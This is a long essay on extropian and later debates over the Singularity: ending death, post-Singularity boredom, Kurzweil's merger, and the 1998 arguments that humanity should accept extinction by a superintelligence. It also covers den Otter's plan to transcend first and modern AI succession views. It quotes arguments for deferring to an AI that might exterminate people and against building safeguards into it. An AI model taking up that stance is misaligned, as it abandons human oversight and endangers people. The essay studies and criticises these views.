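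The appeal fits poorly with the rest of the essay, in which Yudkowsky also promised to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. If he can say nothing about that life, he can't say that it contains no torture chambers. Calling the meaning of life "interim" helps a little, since it leaves the final answer to smarter minds, but people still can't know whether they would like that answer.

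Yudkowsky gave a calmer and better argument in a later essay, "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism". If a six-year-old girl is lying unconscious on a railway line, anyone who can save her should, and anyone who can cure a 45-year-old man of a disabling illness should cure him. Both judgements seem to follow from a general rule that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad. The rule has no age limit, so it also covers a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel unwell. Anyone who thinks life stops being worth extending at some age has to name that age and justify it. Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters whether the rescuer uses a stretcher, penicillin or medical nanotechnology that nobody has invented yet.

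This is a good argument against an age limit, but people can agree about the girl without agreeing about death in general. In *Not Very Anti-Death*, Jeff Kaufman says he is not in favour of death but not all that much against it either. He thinks a death is bad because of its effect on the people who remain and because of what it makes impossible. He would presumably pull the girl off the line too. But in his view a world without death isn't better by definition, and its advocates would have to show what people gain from it.

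The examples are also unusually simple, because the rescuer gives up nothing, nobody else is in danger, and the girl is the same girl afterwards. If the only way to save her were to send the train towards other people, or to turn her into something very different, the simple rule would no longer be enough. The extropians disagreed about whether the Singularity resembles the simple rescue or the complicated one.

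Damien Broderick added scarcity, and some of the crime that comes with it, to the list of evils. In his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion, he asked why anyone would bother to steal goods if they could make their own in a "matter-compiler", a machine that assembles things to order. He thought people might also rewrite their DNA and so lose their fear of disease and death.

### Growth by choice

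Max More wanted growth as well as rescue. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) compared their expectations in an exchange on the website of Kurzweil, an inventor who had become the best-known forecaster of the Singularity. More said he had always been dissatisfied with the limits of people's wisdom, emotional development and physical ability. After giving up on religion and on psychic phenomena, which had interested him in his early teens, he concluded that people could get past their limits only through science and technology "steered by human values".

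He summed up his outlook as perpetual progress, practical optimism and self-transformation, which closely matches the extropian principles. He took from Nietzsche the idea that a human being is a bridge and not a goal, but he didn't despise people for being unfinished. He saw them as still developing through their own work.

More's ideal is attractive because it leaves each person in charge. The posthuman condition he described combines agelessness, superintelligence and the power to reshape one's own body and emotions, and he expected people to reach it in stages and at different times. He thought it fairly likely that very long life would come before superintelligence. A person could then accept long life, live with it for a century or two, and decide about superintelligence later. They would risk far less than someone who had to accept everything at once.

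More would probably have disliked the word "gift". He denied that the Singularity was inevitable and said it would take vast amounts of hard work and some wisdom and luck. His position also depends on people being able to refuse the Singularity. Gregory Benford thought they could, because most of humanity would take no part in it and would barely be aware of it. That is reassuring only if those who take part leave everyone else enough to live on, and Vinge doubted that the participants would depend on everyone else for long.

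### Does life need death to be sweet?

Broderick was amazed that some people would refuse an endless life even if it came with no conditions. They argued that every good depends on its opposite, and that life would lose its sweetness without the pain of losing it. Broderick allowed that they had a point, since hunger does make a meal taste better, but he didn't think such contrasts were a good basis for morality. He asked whether freedom requires an underclass of slaves, and whether healthy people enjoy their health only because somebody else may be dying in agony from cancer. He called this thinking "a doctrine of cowed consolation", the sort of thing prisoners mutter when they have no prospect of escape and no desire to attempt it.

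He thought it was equally slavish to ask what people would do with their freedom from death, because they would do whatever they wished. He expected some people to waste it, as they waste their lives now. Others would find the open future unbearable and end their lives, a choice he thought everyone else must respect.

Broderick expected everyone else to awaken slowly. A person with a century to live spends about a quarter of it learning the basics of being human and at least another quarter in failing health. Anyone can take up the violin or a new language in middle age, but few people do, and the friends of those who do put it down to a mid-life crisis. He thought that even ordinary people would attempt such things if they did not expect to decline, and that following the progress of science would become one of their great pastimes.

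The prison comparison is the most memorable part of Broderick's argument and probably the weakest. It explains why people might want to believe that death gives life its value, but a consoling belief can still be true. The comparisons with slavery and cancer are more useful because they show that people can enjoy a good thing without anyone suffering its opposite. Even the hunger example supports him, since a person can be hungry before dinner without there being a famine. Someone could still reply that some goods, such as courage, require real danger. But that claim is much smaller than the one Broderick was attacking, and it would hardly justify keeping cancer.

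Broderick therefore makes a strong case that a valuable life doesn't need suffering, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would remove the suffering. People who stop making excuses for suffering still suffer, and a superintelligence might oppress them too. In a short talk from 2007, Yudkowsky said that an AI with advanced nanotechnology might feed the hungry and heal the sick, or it might instantly wipe out the human species. He thought the outcome probably depended on how somebody had made that AI. This view is very different from the instruction to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

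Broderick himself wondered whether hope in the "Spike", his name for the Singularity, was no better than a cargo cult, in which people wait for salvation to arrive from elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted in *The Singularity Is Far*, his reply to Kurzweil, that people might achieve eternal life within a century, though he thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He didn't think the possibility excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease and climate change by ordinary means.

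### Would people run out of things to do?

A world without suffering might still be dull. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state, as long as somebody could measure success objectively. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" In 1998 he accepted examples from another commentator, Michael Nielsen, of clear goals that would remain unattainable, but a few such goals are not much to occupy someone for a million years.

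In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky looked for at least one kind of fun that could last forever without exhausting all the problems or cheating by switching off boredom. He was particularly concerned that a mind able to see and alter everything in itself might look at its lowest level and find only mechanical repetition.

Yudkowsky replied to this by imagining a woman called Carol who has to carry out, one step at a time, the operations of a computer program that is having fun. Carol would soon be bored, because she gives her whole attention to repetitive steps and can't see what they add up to. The program doesn't have to be bored too, just as people don't get bored from their visual cortex processing images all day. A mind that could redesign itself could exempt its lowest-level operations from whatever makes it feel bored.

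It is harder to show that there would always be new problems. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube is fun, but solving another scrambled cube with the same method is much less fun. A smarter mind would get bored sooner, because it would notice that a seemingly new puzzle, such as a four-dimensional cube, is really the old one. But it would also understand problems that a duller mind could not. Yudkowsky thought that the supply of new problems would grow faster than the old ones became boring. His example was the step from apes to humans, who tire of problems that would occupy an ape for years but have plenty of more interesting ones.

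The number of problems that can be written down grows very quickly with the length of the description. Ten binary digits can label 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different problems, and twenty can label 2²⁰, which is more than a million. Most of these problems would be no fun, though, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no mathematical proof that the enjoyable ones multiply at the same rate.

Yudkowsky also doubted that abstract puzzles alone could keep anyone happy for a million years. People enjoy food because evolution attached pleasure to tasting, chewing and swallowing as well as to the calories. An uploaded person could eat a million bags of virtual crisps without gaining weight, but he considered this unenlightened, and stimulating the pleasure centre directly even worse. He proposed attaching emotions such as tension and anticipation to an endless supply of new problems, with rewards for each part of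 a task as well as for finishing it. He thought social games could become more complex and absorbing in the same way.

Yudkowsky found love a harder problem, because in a safe universe nobody would have the chance to save a loved one's life. A person could still help their partner conquer a kingdom in an online game, but the help would matter much less if the partner didn't mind failing. People would have to either keep a little unhappiness or adjust their emotions until a large favour felt as satisfying as a rescue. Yudkowsky doubted that keeping unhappiness for this purpose was worth it and hoped for a more elegant solution. He would not be disturbed if altruism became rare, as long as everyone got to do at least one altruistic thing. He had no regrets about losing fear, writing that "life does not become less meaningful if you are never, ever afraid of snakes."

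He claimed only to have described one kind of lasting fun that present-day people could understand. His description assumed that future minds keep part of the human emotional design, which he called a rather shaky assumption. Still, it is enough to answer anyone who says that an endless life must be boring. He later replaced the essay with a longer series on the same subject.

But the solution would require people to change what bores them and what moves them. Yudkowsky considered these changes desirable as well as acceptable. He conceded that a story about daily life after the Singularity would probably make less emotional sense to readers who had not made these changes than a story set in their own world. Someone fond of their present emotions could reasonably object to being told that they will lose only evils.

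### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil thought people could share in the new intelligence by joining it. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) described the event as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he later promised intelligent robots small enough to work inside people's bodies and brains, which would overcome pollution and poverty and vastly lengthen life.

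In the 2002 exchange, Kurzweil objected when More referred to "the remaining human future". He thought the phrase encouraged people to believe they were about to lose something profound, and that this mistake lay behind much of the opposition to the new technologies. He preferred to call the period after the Singularity "post biological", not "post human". Engineers would base the new intelligence on human designs and the workings of the human brain, so he thought it could properly count as human and keep the better human values. He believed he and More agreed that "nothing of true value needs to be lost".

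By merging with the new intelligence, people would avoid one of the worst problems with a separate superintelligence, which is having to depend on its kindness. In one version of the Singularity that More described, AIs improve themselves without human hardware to slow them down. People have no guaranteed place in it, and they do well only if the AIs are kind enough to raise them to their own level by uploading them.

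However, Kurzweil said only that nothing of value *needs* to be lost. He described keeping human values as a goal rather than predicting that it would happen. He also expected the period of growing closeness between people and machines to be quite short. He calculated that by about the middle of the century, nonbiological intelligence would be many trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence. The biological part of a merged person would then be a tiny fraction of the whole, and anyone who had declined to merge would be just as far behind as in More's frightening version.

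He also did not show that everyone would be able to join, though he had some evidence that new technology reaches people faster and more cheaply than it used to. In 1985, speech-recognition software with a vocabulary of a thousand words cost $5,000. By 2002, a much better program with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words cost $50. If human enhancement followed the same path, it would not be limited to the rich for long.

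More was also concerned about people "left behind, temporarily or permanently" for reasons other than price. His examples included a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical attention, a dissident executed by the state, and a patient who dies because religious conservatives have halted stem cell research. Cheaper technology would not have saved any of them. He thought such setbacks would probably be temporary and local, but anyone who dies during one is left behind permanently.

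### Vinge's caution

Vinge sided with Broderick against the people who say that life needs death, but he warned that "radical optimism has apocalyptic endpoints". He thought this would hold even if people's wishes came true exactly as they intended, with no hidden "monkey's paw" catches. (In the story, a magic paw grants wishes with horrible consequences.)

To make somebody immortal or far more intelligent, people would have to study mortality and self-awareness very closely. Vinge found that both became more diffuse and elusive the more closely he looked at them. Most people consider their own self-awareness the most concrete thing in their lives, and he expected them to be very surprised if they got tools that could work on it directly.

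Vinge's claim that nobody could live for a billion years without outgrowing their old self is a serious difficulty for the case that the Singularity is a gift. That case assumes that the same person would remain, better off without death and disease. If Vinge was right, even an honest offer of endless life might lead to the end of the person who accepted it. People who want only to be rid of their illnesses might well object.

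In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already imagined a remedy, a future called "The Archive" in which people can upgrade themselves until nothing remains of the old personality, while earlier versions of them live on as backups. He thought it was probably the most fun place to be from a human perspective, with a good and meaningful life and "gods to talk to", but he gave it a low probability. He considered it more likely that superintelligences would leave the universe altogether, giving humanity little except perhaps a few interesting artefacts.

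### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a milder version of the case in June 2025, in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, and expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Faster scientific progress and higher productivity would enormously improve the quality of life. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had wanted to be rid of the world as it was in 1996, Altman promised his readers that they would keep the parts they liked, such as loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes.

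Altman conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear and called this one of the very hard parts. He expected people to find new things to do, as they had after earlier upheavals, and pointed out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many modern jobs fake. He also thought the world would get richer so quickly that people could seriously consider policies they could never have afforded.

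He also acknowledged serious safety problems. Developers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which he explained as making sure AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they would have to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it.

These are very large conditions, and Altman was running one of the companies that would have to meet them. In 1996 Yudkowsky had told people to reach the Singularity as fast as they could, but by Altman's account they have to solve at least one very difficult problem before the gift is safe to accept. Altman's answer about jobs is also incomplete, because a richer world could afford to compensate people who lost their livelihoods, but somebody would still have to decide to pay them.

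## The case for accepting any sacrifice, including humanity

Altman, Kurzweil and More recommend the Singularity for its benefits to people. In 1998 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued that people should want it even if it killed everyone. He later abandoned this position and wrote about his mistake in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

He stated it most bluntly in his comment for Hanson's discussion, where he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He would balance both interests for as long as he could, but "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

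### The interim goal

Yudkowsky did not claim to know that machines matter more than people. He started from ignorance about what matters at all. His comment on Vinge contains a short version of the reasoning, and in December 1998 he wrote out the rest for Alejandro Dubrovsky, a list member who had asked to see it. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Either some goal is really worth pursuing or none is. If none is, every choice is as good as every other, so people lose nothing by acting as if one is.
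2. Nobody yet knows what that goal is.
3. A superintelligence would be better than people at working it out, more likely to be moved by it, and better equipped to achieve it.
4. Creating a superintelligence is therefore the best goal to adopt in the meantime, whatever the ultimate good turns out to be.
5. If the superintelligence then exterminates humanity, it will have reasons so compelling that anyone intelligent enough to follow them would agree.

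The opening move is a small piece of decision theory. Let p be the probability that something really matters. If it does, suppose that building a superintelligence is worth A and not building one is worth B. If nothing matters, both are worth 0. The expected values are then

build: p × A + (1 − p) × 0
don't build: p × B + (1 − p) × 0

Building comes out ahead whenever A is greater than B, for any p above zero, however small. The argument is valid up to the conclusion that a person can be almost sure life is meaningless and still have a reason to act.

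The argument also depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. In January 1999 Yudkowsky set out his version, which he called Externalism, in three rules. The first was that questions of right and wrong are questions of true and false, the same kind of question as what a particle's mass is. The second was that nobody knows the answers. The third was that the answers are probably as strange as quantum physics, because human instincts have no influence on them.

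That last rule matters most for the question of sacrifice because it removes the ordinary objection to extinction, which is that people don't want it. Paul Hughes, another list member, said that if he had to choose between logic and survival, he would choose survival every time. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that anyone who puts survival first is only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He also saw fun as an arbitrary set of instructions from evolution.

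Yudkowsky knew that he might be wrong about realism. In the comment on Vinge, he described the alternative, that morality depends on the observer and comes from evolution instead of logic. If so, he wrote, he "could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He had little argument against this alternative. In a post on subjective morality, he admitted that he didn't know whether blowing up a shop was actually wrong or merely not to his taste, so he gave priority to whatever would follow if there were an objective answer.

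### Values that do not cancel out

The argument first goes wrong with that priority. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) pointed out that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities, because a goal might have value to one person and none to anybody else. If an AI broke Fabulich down for spare parts, the AI may see the result as good and Fabulich may see it as bad. If value is subjective, both are correct, and Fabulich would have a good reason not to help build the AI.

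Invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that value is objective, in which case building the AI is worth +10, and a 30% chance that value is subjective, in which case Fabulich's death is worth −100 to him. The remaining 20%, in which nothing matters, still adds nothing to the total. For Fabulich the total is 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −25, so he should refuse.

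Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the section Fabulich had read was out of date. His design for an AI no longer assumed that morality was objective. The AI only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Yudkowsky said Fabulich could add "to the AI" after that phrase. This assumption may be enough to make the AI act, but Fabulich had asked for a reason to want the AI built, and it doesn't give him one.

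Bostrom disputed the claim that people don't know what is good. He thought probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could write down many more such truths. If people already know some of what is good, they don't have to leave the whole question to a superintelligence. For example, it might be better if the people now alive get the chance to survive. If so, anyone working towards the Singularity should take that into account.

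Yudkowsky conceded that if the premise of ignorance was wrong, "it takes my argument with it", but he did not concede that the premise was wrong. He put the probability that such torture is not right at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He argued that if survival really was the moral thing to secure, the superintelligences would see that for themselves.

His own figures make this hard to accept. On the same day, he told Hughes he was 98% confident that the Singularity was good, if anything is, and about 92% confident without that assumption. He was therefore roughly as sure of a conclusion drawn from a long chain of reasoning about minds nobody had encountered as he was that torturing people for fun is not right. If he had that much doubt about an easy moral judgement, he should have been much more sceptical about whether the Singularity was good.

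In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky identifies another assumption he had made without noticing. He had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion that would bind any mind that worked it out, so he took for granted that whatever logic might compel an arbitrary mind to do was what humans mean by "right".

The conclusion about extermination has a different defect, which is that nothing could count against it. Yudkowsky argued in his comment that the superintelligences would think of any rational objection themselves, and would change course or shut down if the objection was sound. But a machine that killed everyone for excellent moral reasons and a machine that killed everyone through a programming error would look the same to the people it was killing. He saw part of this difficulty. If superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, he told Bostrom, there would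 be "a REAL problem", and he knew no way to find out short of trying. People could run that experiment only once. (Bostrom doubted that intelligence makes anything moral in the first place.)

The argument also has an odd practical consequence, which came up in the thread *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity*. If a superintelligence would logically wipe out its makers, and the makers are clever enough to see this, they won't build it. The argument can persuade only people who don't believe they will die or who, like Yudkowsky, have decided not to mind.

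### "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams"

Yudkowsky (1998) explained how he came not to mind in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on 7 September 1998, a few days before Hanson's debate opened on the list. He recalled that as a boy he had wanted to live as an upload, walk through his favourite fictional worlds, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he read Vinge and found a new dream. When he wrote "Staring Into The Singularity", he was sure that the Powers, the extropians' name for superintelligences after the Singularity, would be ethical. He concluded that he would survive and become one of them.

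By 1998 this conclusion struck him as suspiciously convenient. He thought a good philosophy should contradict you, because then you know you aren't just rationalising your wishes. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethical beings would refrain from taking people apart for spare atoms. Efficiency alone might require it, even if people posed no threat. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race as the only reward for his service.

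He was right to distrust a belief that promised him everything he wanted, but he seems to have overcorrected, because an unwelcome conclusion is no more likely to be true than a welcome one. He noticed that he had no good reason to expect survival, and he could also have asked whether he had a good reason to expect ethics.

He offered the consolations that every earlier generation has died and that humanity will certainly be gone in a billion years. He added that it might not be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater and so gave meaning to all its dead ancestors. The comparison with earlier generations is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of them died knowing that other people would carry on, which a generation with no human successors could not do.

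Yudkowsky wrote in the post that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of the various outcomes, including one in which people would be upgraded instead of killed, ranged from 0% to 90%. This position follows easily from certain values, even though it sounds absurd that a person's chance of being killed should make no difference to what they support.

Suppose that human survival is worth 100 units. Building a superintelligence is worth whatever the superintelligence is worth in itself, plus 100 times the chance that people survive it. These numbers are invented too:

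| Worth of the superintelligence in itself | Value of building it if people have no chance of surviving | Value if they have a 50% chance | Value if they have a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,090 |
| 30 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

Whether these are good bargains depends on what happens if people refuse. If humanity's survival is worth 100 and it has a 50% chance of surviving without a Singularity, refusal is worth 50. Someone who values the superintelligence at 1,000 should then build it whatever humanity's chance of surviving it. Someone who values it at 30 should build it only if that chance is above 20%, and someone who cares only about people should insist on more than 50%.

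But if humanity is certain to destroy itself anyway, refusing to build superhuman AI gains nothing, and building it is never the worse choice. Yudkowsky also believed something close to this. A list member who wrote as den Otter objected that people couldn't rely on surviving the Singularity. Yudkowsky agreed that they couldn't assume a 90% chance of survival, but thought they could act as if they had one. He wrote that their only choice was between dying in a nuclear war, dying in a war fought with nanotechnology, and having a Singularity. Elsewhere he wrote more mildly that superhuman AI was "probably better" than leaving things to human minds until they blew themselves up.

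His claim about the odds follows from either of two beliefs he held, that a superintelligence would be enormously valuable and that humanity was doomed without one. He offered little evidence for either. The prediction of doom also makes extinction seem a much smaller loss than it would be if people had a fair chance of surviving without a superintelligence.

The table leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence is worth less than nothing. Even with a 98% chance that it is good, its expected value is negative if a good outcome is worth 1 unit and a bad one −100: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. Yudkowsky gave probabilities for whether the Singularity was good, but he didn't estimate how bad it would be if it wasn't.

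### Accepting extinction and proposing it

On 4 December 1998 Yudkowsky told Hughes that he had "never proposed to personally exterminate humanity". He had only said that extermination might be ethically correct, and that he would defer to a superintelligence on the question even if he knew that everybody would die. He also said he would hardly be disappointed if people could grow slowly into Powers instead.

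Yudkowsky asked Hughes to imagine that someone could travel back in time and either cause or prevent the Cro-Magnons' extermination of the Neanderthals. He said he knew of no question more morally ambiguous, and that he wouldn't decide it unless he had to. His answer suggests that he didn't simply believe smarter beings should replace duller ones, since that belief would have made the question easy. Hughes was not persuaded. He accepted that the Singularity might contain an intelligence vastly greater than his own, but he thought he had no more reason to die for its development than a child with a severe mental disability had to die for Hughes's.

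Yudkowsky also limited what he would do to reach the Singularity. He told Bostrom that for him the ends could not justify the means, and that any being short of a superintelligence was still bound by the rules of social cooperation. He would not grossly violate those rules, which excludes murder or sabotage. This separates him from fanatics of other causes who have used the promise of a glorious future to justify killing.

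The limit restricts much less once the machine exists. Yudkowsky said he would not be responsible in any way for the actions of an ethical superintelligence, even if he had built it himself and had correctly predicted what it would do. Most people would not accept this claim from the builder of anything else. An engineer who builds a dam knowing that its water will drown a town is to blame for the drowning. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a superintelligence, unlike water, decides for itself and decides correctly. That reply depends on the earlier question of whether it would decide correctly.

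Two days later, Yudkowsky (1998) went further. Bostrom had suggested that the builders should make sure that superintelligences were kind to people and allowed them to upload. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death", and more certainly evil. He also worried that a built-in rule about human survival would go horribly wrong, but his moral objection didn't depend on that. He was arguing that people should not even try to guarantee a safeguard, whereas someone who merely accepts the risk of extinction can still welcome one that works.

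None of this means that Yudkowsky wanted anyone to die. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) hoped the ultimate good would turn out to be endless growth for every human being in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. He also told Hughes that a rapid Singularity was the best course even for someone loyal only to humanity, since advancing technology would soon let a single person destroy the world. His arguments from survival and from morality therefore both supported a rapid Singularity.

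### Mind children

Hans Moravec had already described the replacement of humanity in warmer terms. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he called intelligent machines the children of our minds. People would benefit from their work for a while, but sooner or later the machines would seek their own fortunes, as natural children do, and humans, their aged parents, would quietly fade away. He thought little need be lost, because the machines would carry human culture forward and could remember almost everything about the people who made them.

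Moravec and Yudkowsky reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Moravec valued the machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit what people had learned and continue humanity much as children continue a family. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would have authority because it was right, regardless of any such connection to humanity. He would therefore have had to agree if it discovered that human culture was worthless, even though that discovery would have taken away what Moravec cared about.

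Moravec also asked for a smaller sacrifice. According to Vinge in 1998, one of Moravec's later scenarios leaves the Earth to old-fashioned humans, with ruthless competition everywhere else. The comparison with children is appealing mostly because fading away is gentler than being taken apart for atoms. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to kill them, and no parent has to give up every other child in the world to have one.

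David Brin, another of Hanson's commentators, also found the comparison appealing. He wrote that good parents want their children to be better than themselves. But he asked whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human, or whether people would become obsolete. Moravec's picture depends heavily on the answer, because a machine that does not see itself as anyone's child has no reason to treat people as its parents.

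Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". This wording blurred the difference between becoming our successors and creating them, though the two would be very different futures for the people involved. He thought nobody would dispute that something smarter than human might evolve or be built in a few million years, and that anyone who accepted this might as well accept it within their own lifetime. But a few million years would also give a species time to change gradually, without any generation having to die for the next.

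### Good and inevitable

Vinge replied to Yudkowsky's comment with more sympathy than he showed to most of the others. He felt "great emotional resonance" with it, and took that as a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and that it was practically inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree on both points, but he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies have won people over with the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes they are true. He advised people to compare events with the scenarios they had imagined, and to take part as constructively as they could.

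The claims that the Singularity is inevitable and that it will be good support each other much better emotionally than logically. The fact that an event is coming is no evidence that it will be good, and if it can't be stopped, nobody's allegiance affects whether it happens. Yudkowsky soon weakened the claim about inevitability. In his comment he had written that the Singularity happens to every species that doesn't destroy itself first. On 7 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) still called it "a gigantic tidal wave" that would not change course to suit anyone's wishes, but he added that it surely wasn't inevitable, because one nuclear war could delay it for hundreds of years. He also quoted another list member's remark that it is a bad idea to wait for the bus if you turn out to be the bus driver.

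Present-day defenders of AI succession, the view that machines should or will take over from humanity, make the same pairing. The best known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: no single authority decides for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

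This is an argument about what will happen, and it could be correct without giving anyone a reason to be pleased. Sutton seemed to recognise that. He said people could see the machines as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified, and that it felt to him like a choice. He prefers pride, for reasons close to Moravec's. He also counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so his prediction doesn't require anybody to die.

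Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, puts more weight on whether the successor deserves to replace humanity. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. He asks that it be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, and he favours international governance because he fears that a race between companies will produce something unworthy. In 1998, Yudkowsky would have left all such judgements to the machine. Faggella's position is more cautious, but it requires people to recognise moral worth in a mind far beyond their own, and there is no agreed test even for whether a machine is conscious.

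Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of transhumanism, calls views of this kind "pro-extinctionist". The label fits Yudkowsky's old position fairly well and Sutton's less well, though Yudkowsky would have protested that he only accepted extinction rather than favored it.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, examines why these ideas spread and makes a criticism very close to Vinge's. People who build advanced AI and also suspect that it may end humanity are in an uncomfortable position. Believing that humanity's replacement would be a good thing relieves the discomfort without requiring them to stop work. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but it gives people who find it attractive, especially those building the successor, a reason to check the argument again.

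## The case for refusing unless one survives as oneself

Yudkowsky could accept extinction because he trusted a superintelligence to be right. Other members of the list would accept a Singularity only if they survived it themselves, and den Otter was the bluntest of them. In March 1999 Yudkowsky said he wasn't picky about the kind of Singularity he got because he put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. Den Otter replied that people had to be picky, and that the only acceptable kind was one in which "you personally transcend". He would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of posthuman gods, and he thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay it until he could personally transcend.

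He reasoned that nobody can predict a Power, so any Power other than oneself, whether an AI or an uploaded neighbour, is an unacceptable threat. He didn't much care whether morality was objective, because staying alive was a good decision either way, if only because it gave him time to think about such questions. This argument has some force against Yudkowsky, who wanted to hand the question of what matters to a machine because no human knew the answer. People who don't know the answer have a good reason to avoid steps they can't take back. But waiting only helps if it is reasonably safe, and Yudkowsky thought waiting would probably kill everyone.

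Den Otter claimed that all libertarians, anarchists and individualists would have to agree with him. The extropians' principles included self-ownership and self-transformation, and a person who owns their life can hardly want to hand it to a being they can neither understand nor escape. These principles support refusing on one's own behalf, but they give much less support to delaying everyone else, because other people own their lives too and some of them wanted to build an AI. To justify stopping them, den Otter has to treat a mind as an attack merely because he can't predict it.

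### Getting there first

If every Power is a threat to everyone else, the safest course is to become the first one. Den Otter had already concluded this in September 1998. He wrote that only a handful of people grasped what was coming, and that most of them were transhumanists, which gave the group a huge edge. He thought they should acquire wealth by any effective means, set up a research facility, and reach superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting humans instead of building AIs. In case a war came first, he later proposed a spacecraft that could keep its passengers alive for at least ten years, and a base on Mars where they could continue researching uploading.

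Michael Lorrey objected that somebody has to be first and asked whom den Otter would trust. Lorrey proposed questioning the candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter trusted no one. He thought dangerous people would beat the tests or bribe the examiners, and that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power after the change. He preferred a small group, bound by contract, whose members would pool their money and brains and all transcend at the same moment, though he had no idea what would happen after that.

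Yudkowsky replied to den Otter's refusal within four hours. If everyone reasoned this way, he wrote, only one human being could ever become a Power, so each person would start with a one in six billion chance, and they would all sabotage one another. Even a well-placed person would have at most a one in a hundred chance, and an AI or a war would probably come before the technology they needed. By the dates Yudkowsky thought most realistic, war with nanotechnology would come before 2015, a self-improving AI in 2020, and the first human Power only in 2040. He concluded that, almost regardless of how likely an AI was to be hostile, den Otter would have a better chance of getting whatever he wanted by helping to create one as fast as possible.

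The war did not come, so den Otter had more time than Yudkowsky allowed him. The point about sabotage is stronger because it doesn't depend on any date. Den Otter proposed the contract group to avoid sabotage, but a year later Yudkowsky explained that he expected it to fail because upgrading is a runaway process, so the members couldn't advance at the same pace. The first member able to rewrite their own source code would become the one Power, and the others would be at that member's mercy. A contract wouldn't help them much, since nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

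The plan would also require sacrifices from other people. In August 1999 den Otter suggested testing uploading on animals and then on human volunteers, preferably ones who didn't grasp its full potential. Yudkowsky asked whether he was planning to grab derelicts off the street. Den Otter saw no need to, because it would be easy to find people who were "clueless" and eager. They would have agreed, in a sense, but only because they didn't know what he knew. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that each person's life is their own.

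### Survival or independence

By March 2000 the two men had narrowed their disagreement. Yudkowsky now proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would protect people and carry out their requests as invisibly as an operating system. He gave it a 10% to 70% chance of success, and den Otter's plan to upload 0.1% at most. Den Otter thought the first estimate reasonable, if somewhat optimistic, but still preferred uploading. He argued that a person could outsmart other uploads or make deals with them, but that a mere human could never do either with a transhuman AI.

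Yudkowsky answered that den Otter had mistaken control for an end, when it was only a means. Den Otter himself said he wanted to survive and enjoy it. Control usually helps people survive, Yudkowsky argued, but a person who really wants to live should give it up when it lowers the odds. This is a very good argument against den Otter if Yudkowsky's estimates are even roughly right. A 10% chance is a hundred times better than 0.1%, so den Otter could reasonably refuse only if he valued a safe life under a friendly Power at less than a hundredth of an independent one.

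Paul Hughes argued with Yudkowsky in December 1998, in an exchange that acquired the title "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (The Borg are a *Star Trek* species that absorbs other beings into a single collective.) Hughes (1998) wrote that his allegiance was to himself first, then to the people he cared about most, and only then to the Singularity. He wanted higher intelligence to transform his ego, not delete it. He would rather spend a long and futile life seeking perfection as an individual than join a "collective borganism" that might satisfy him more. Better odds of survival wouldn't change this preference.

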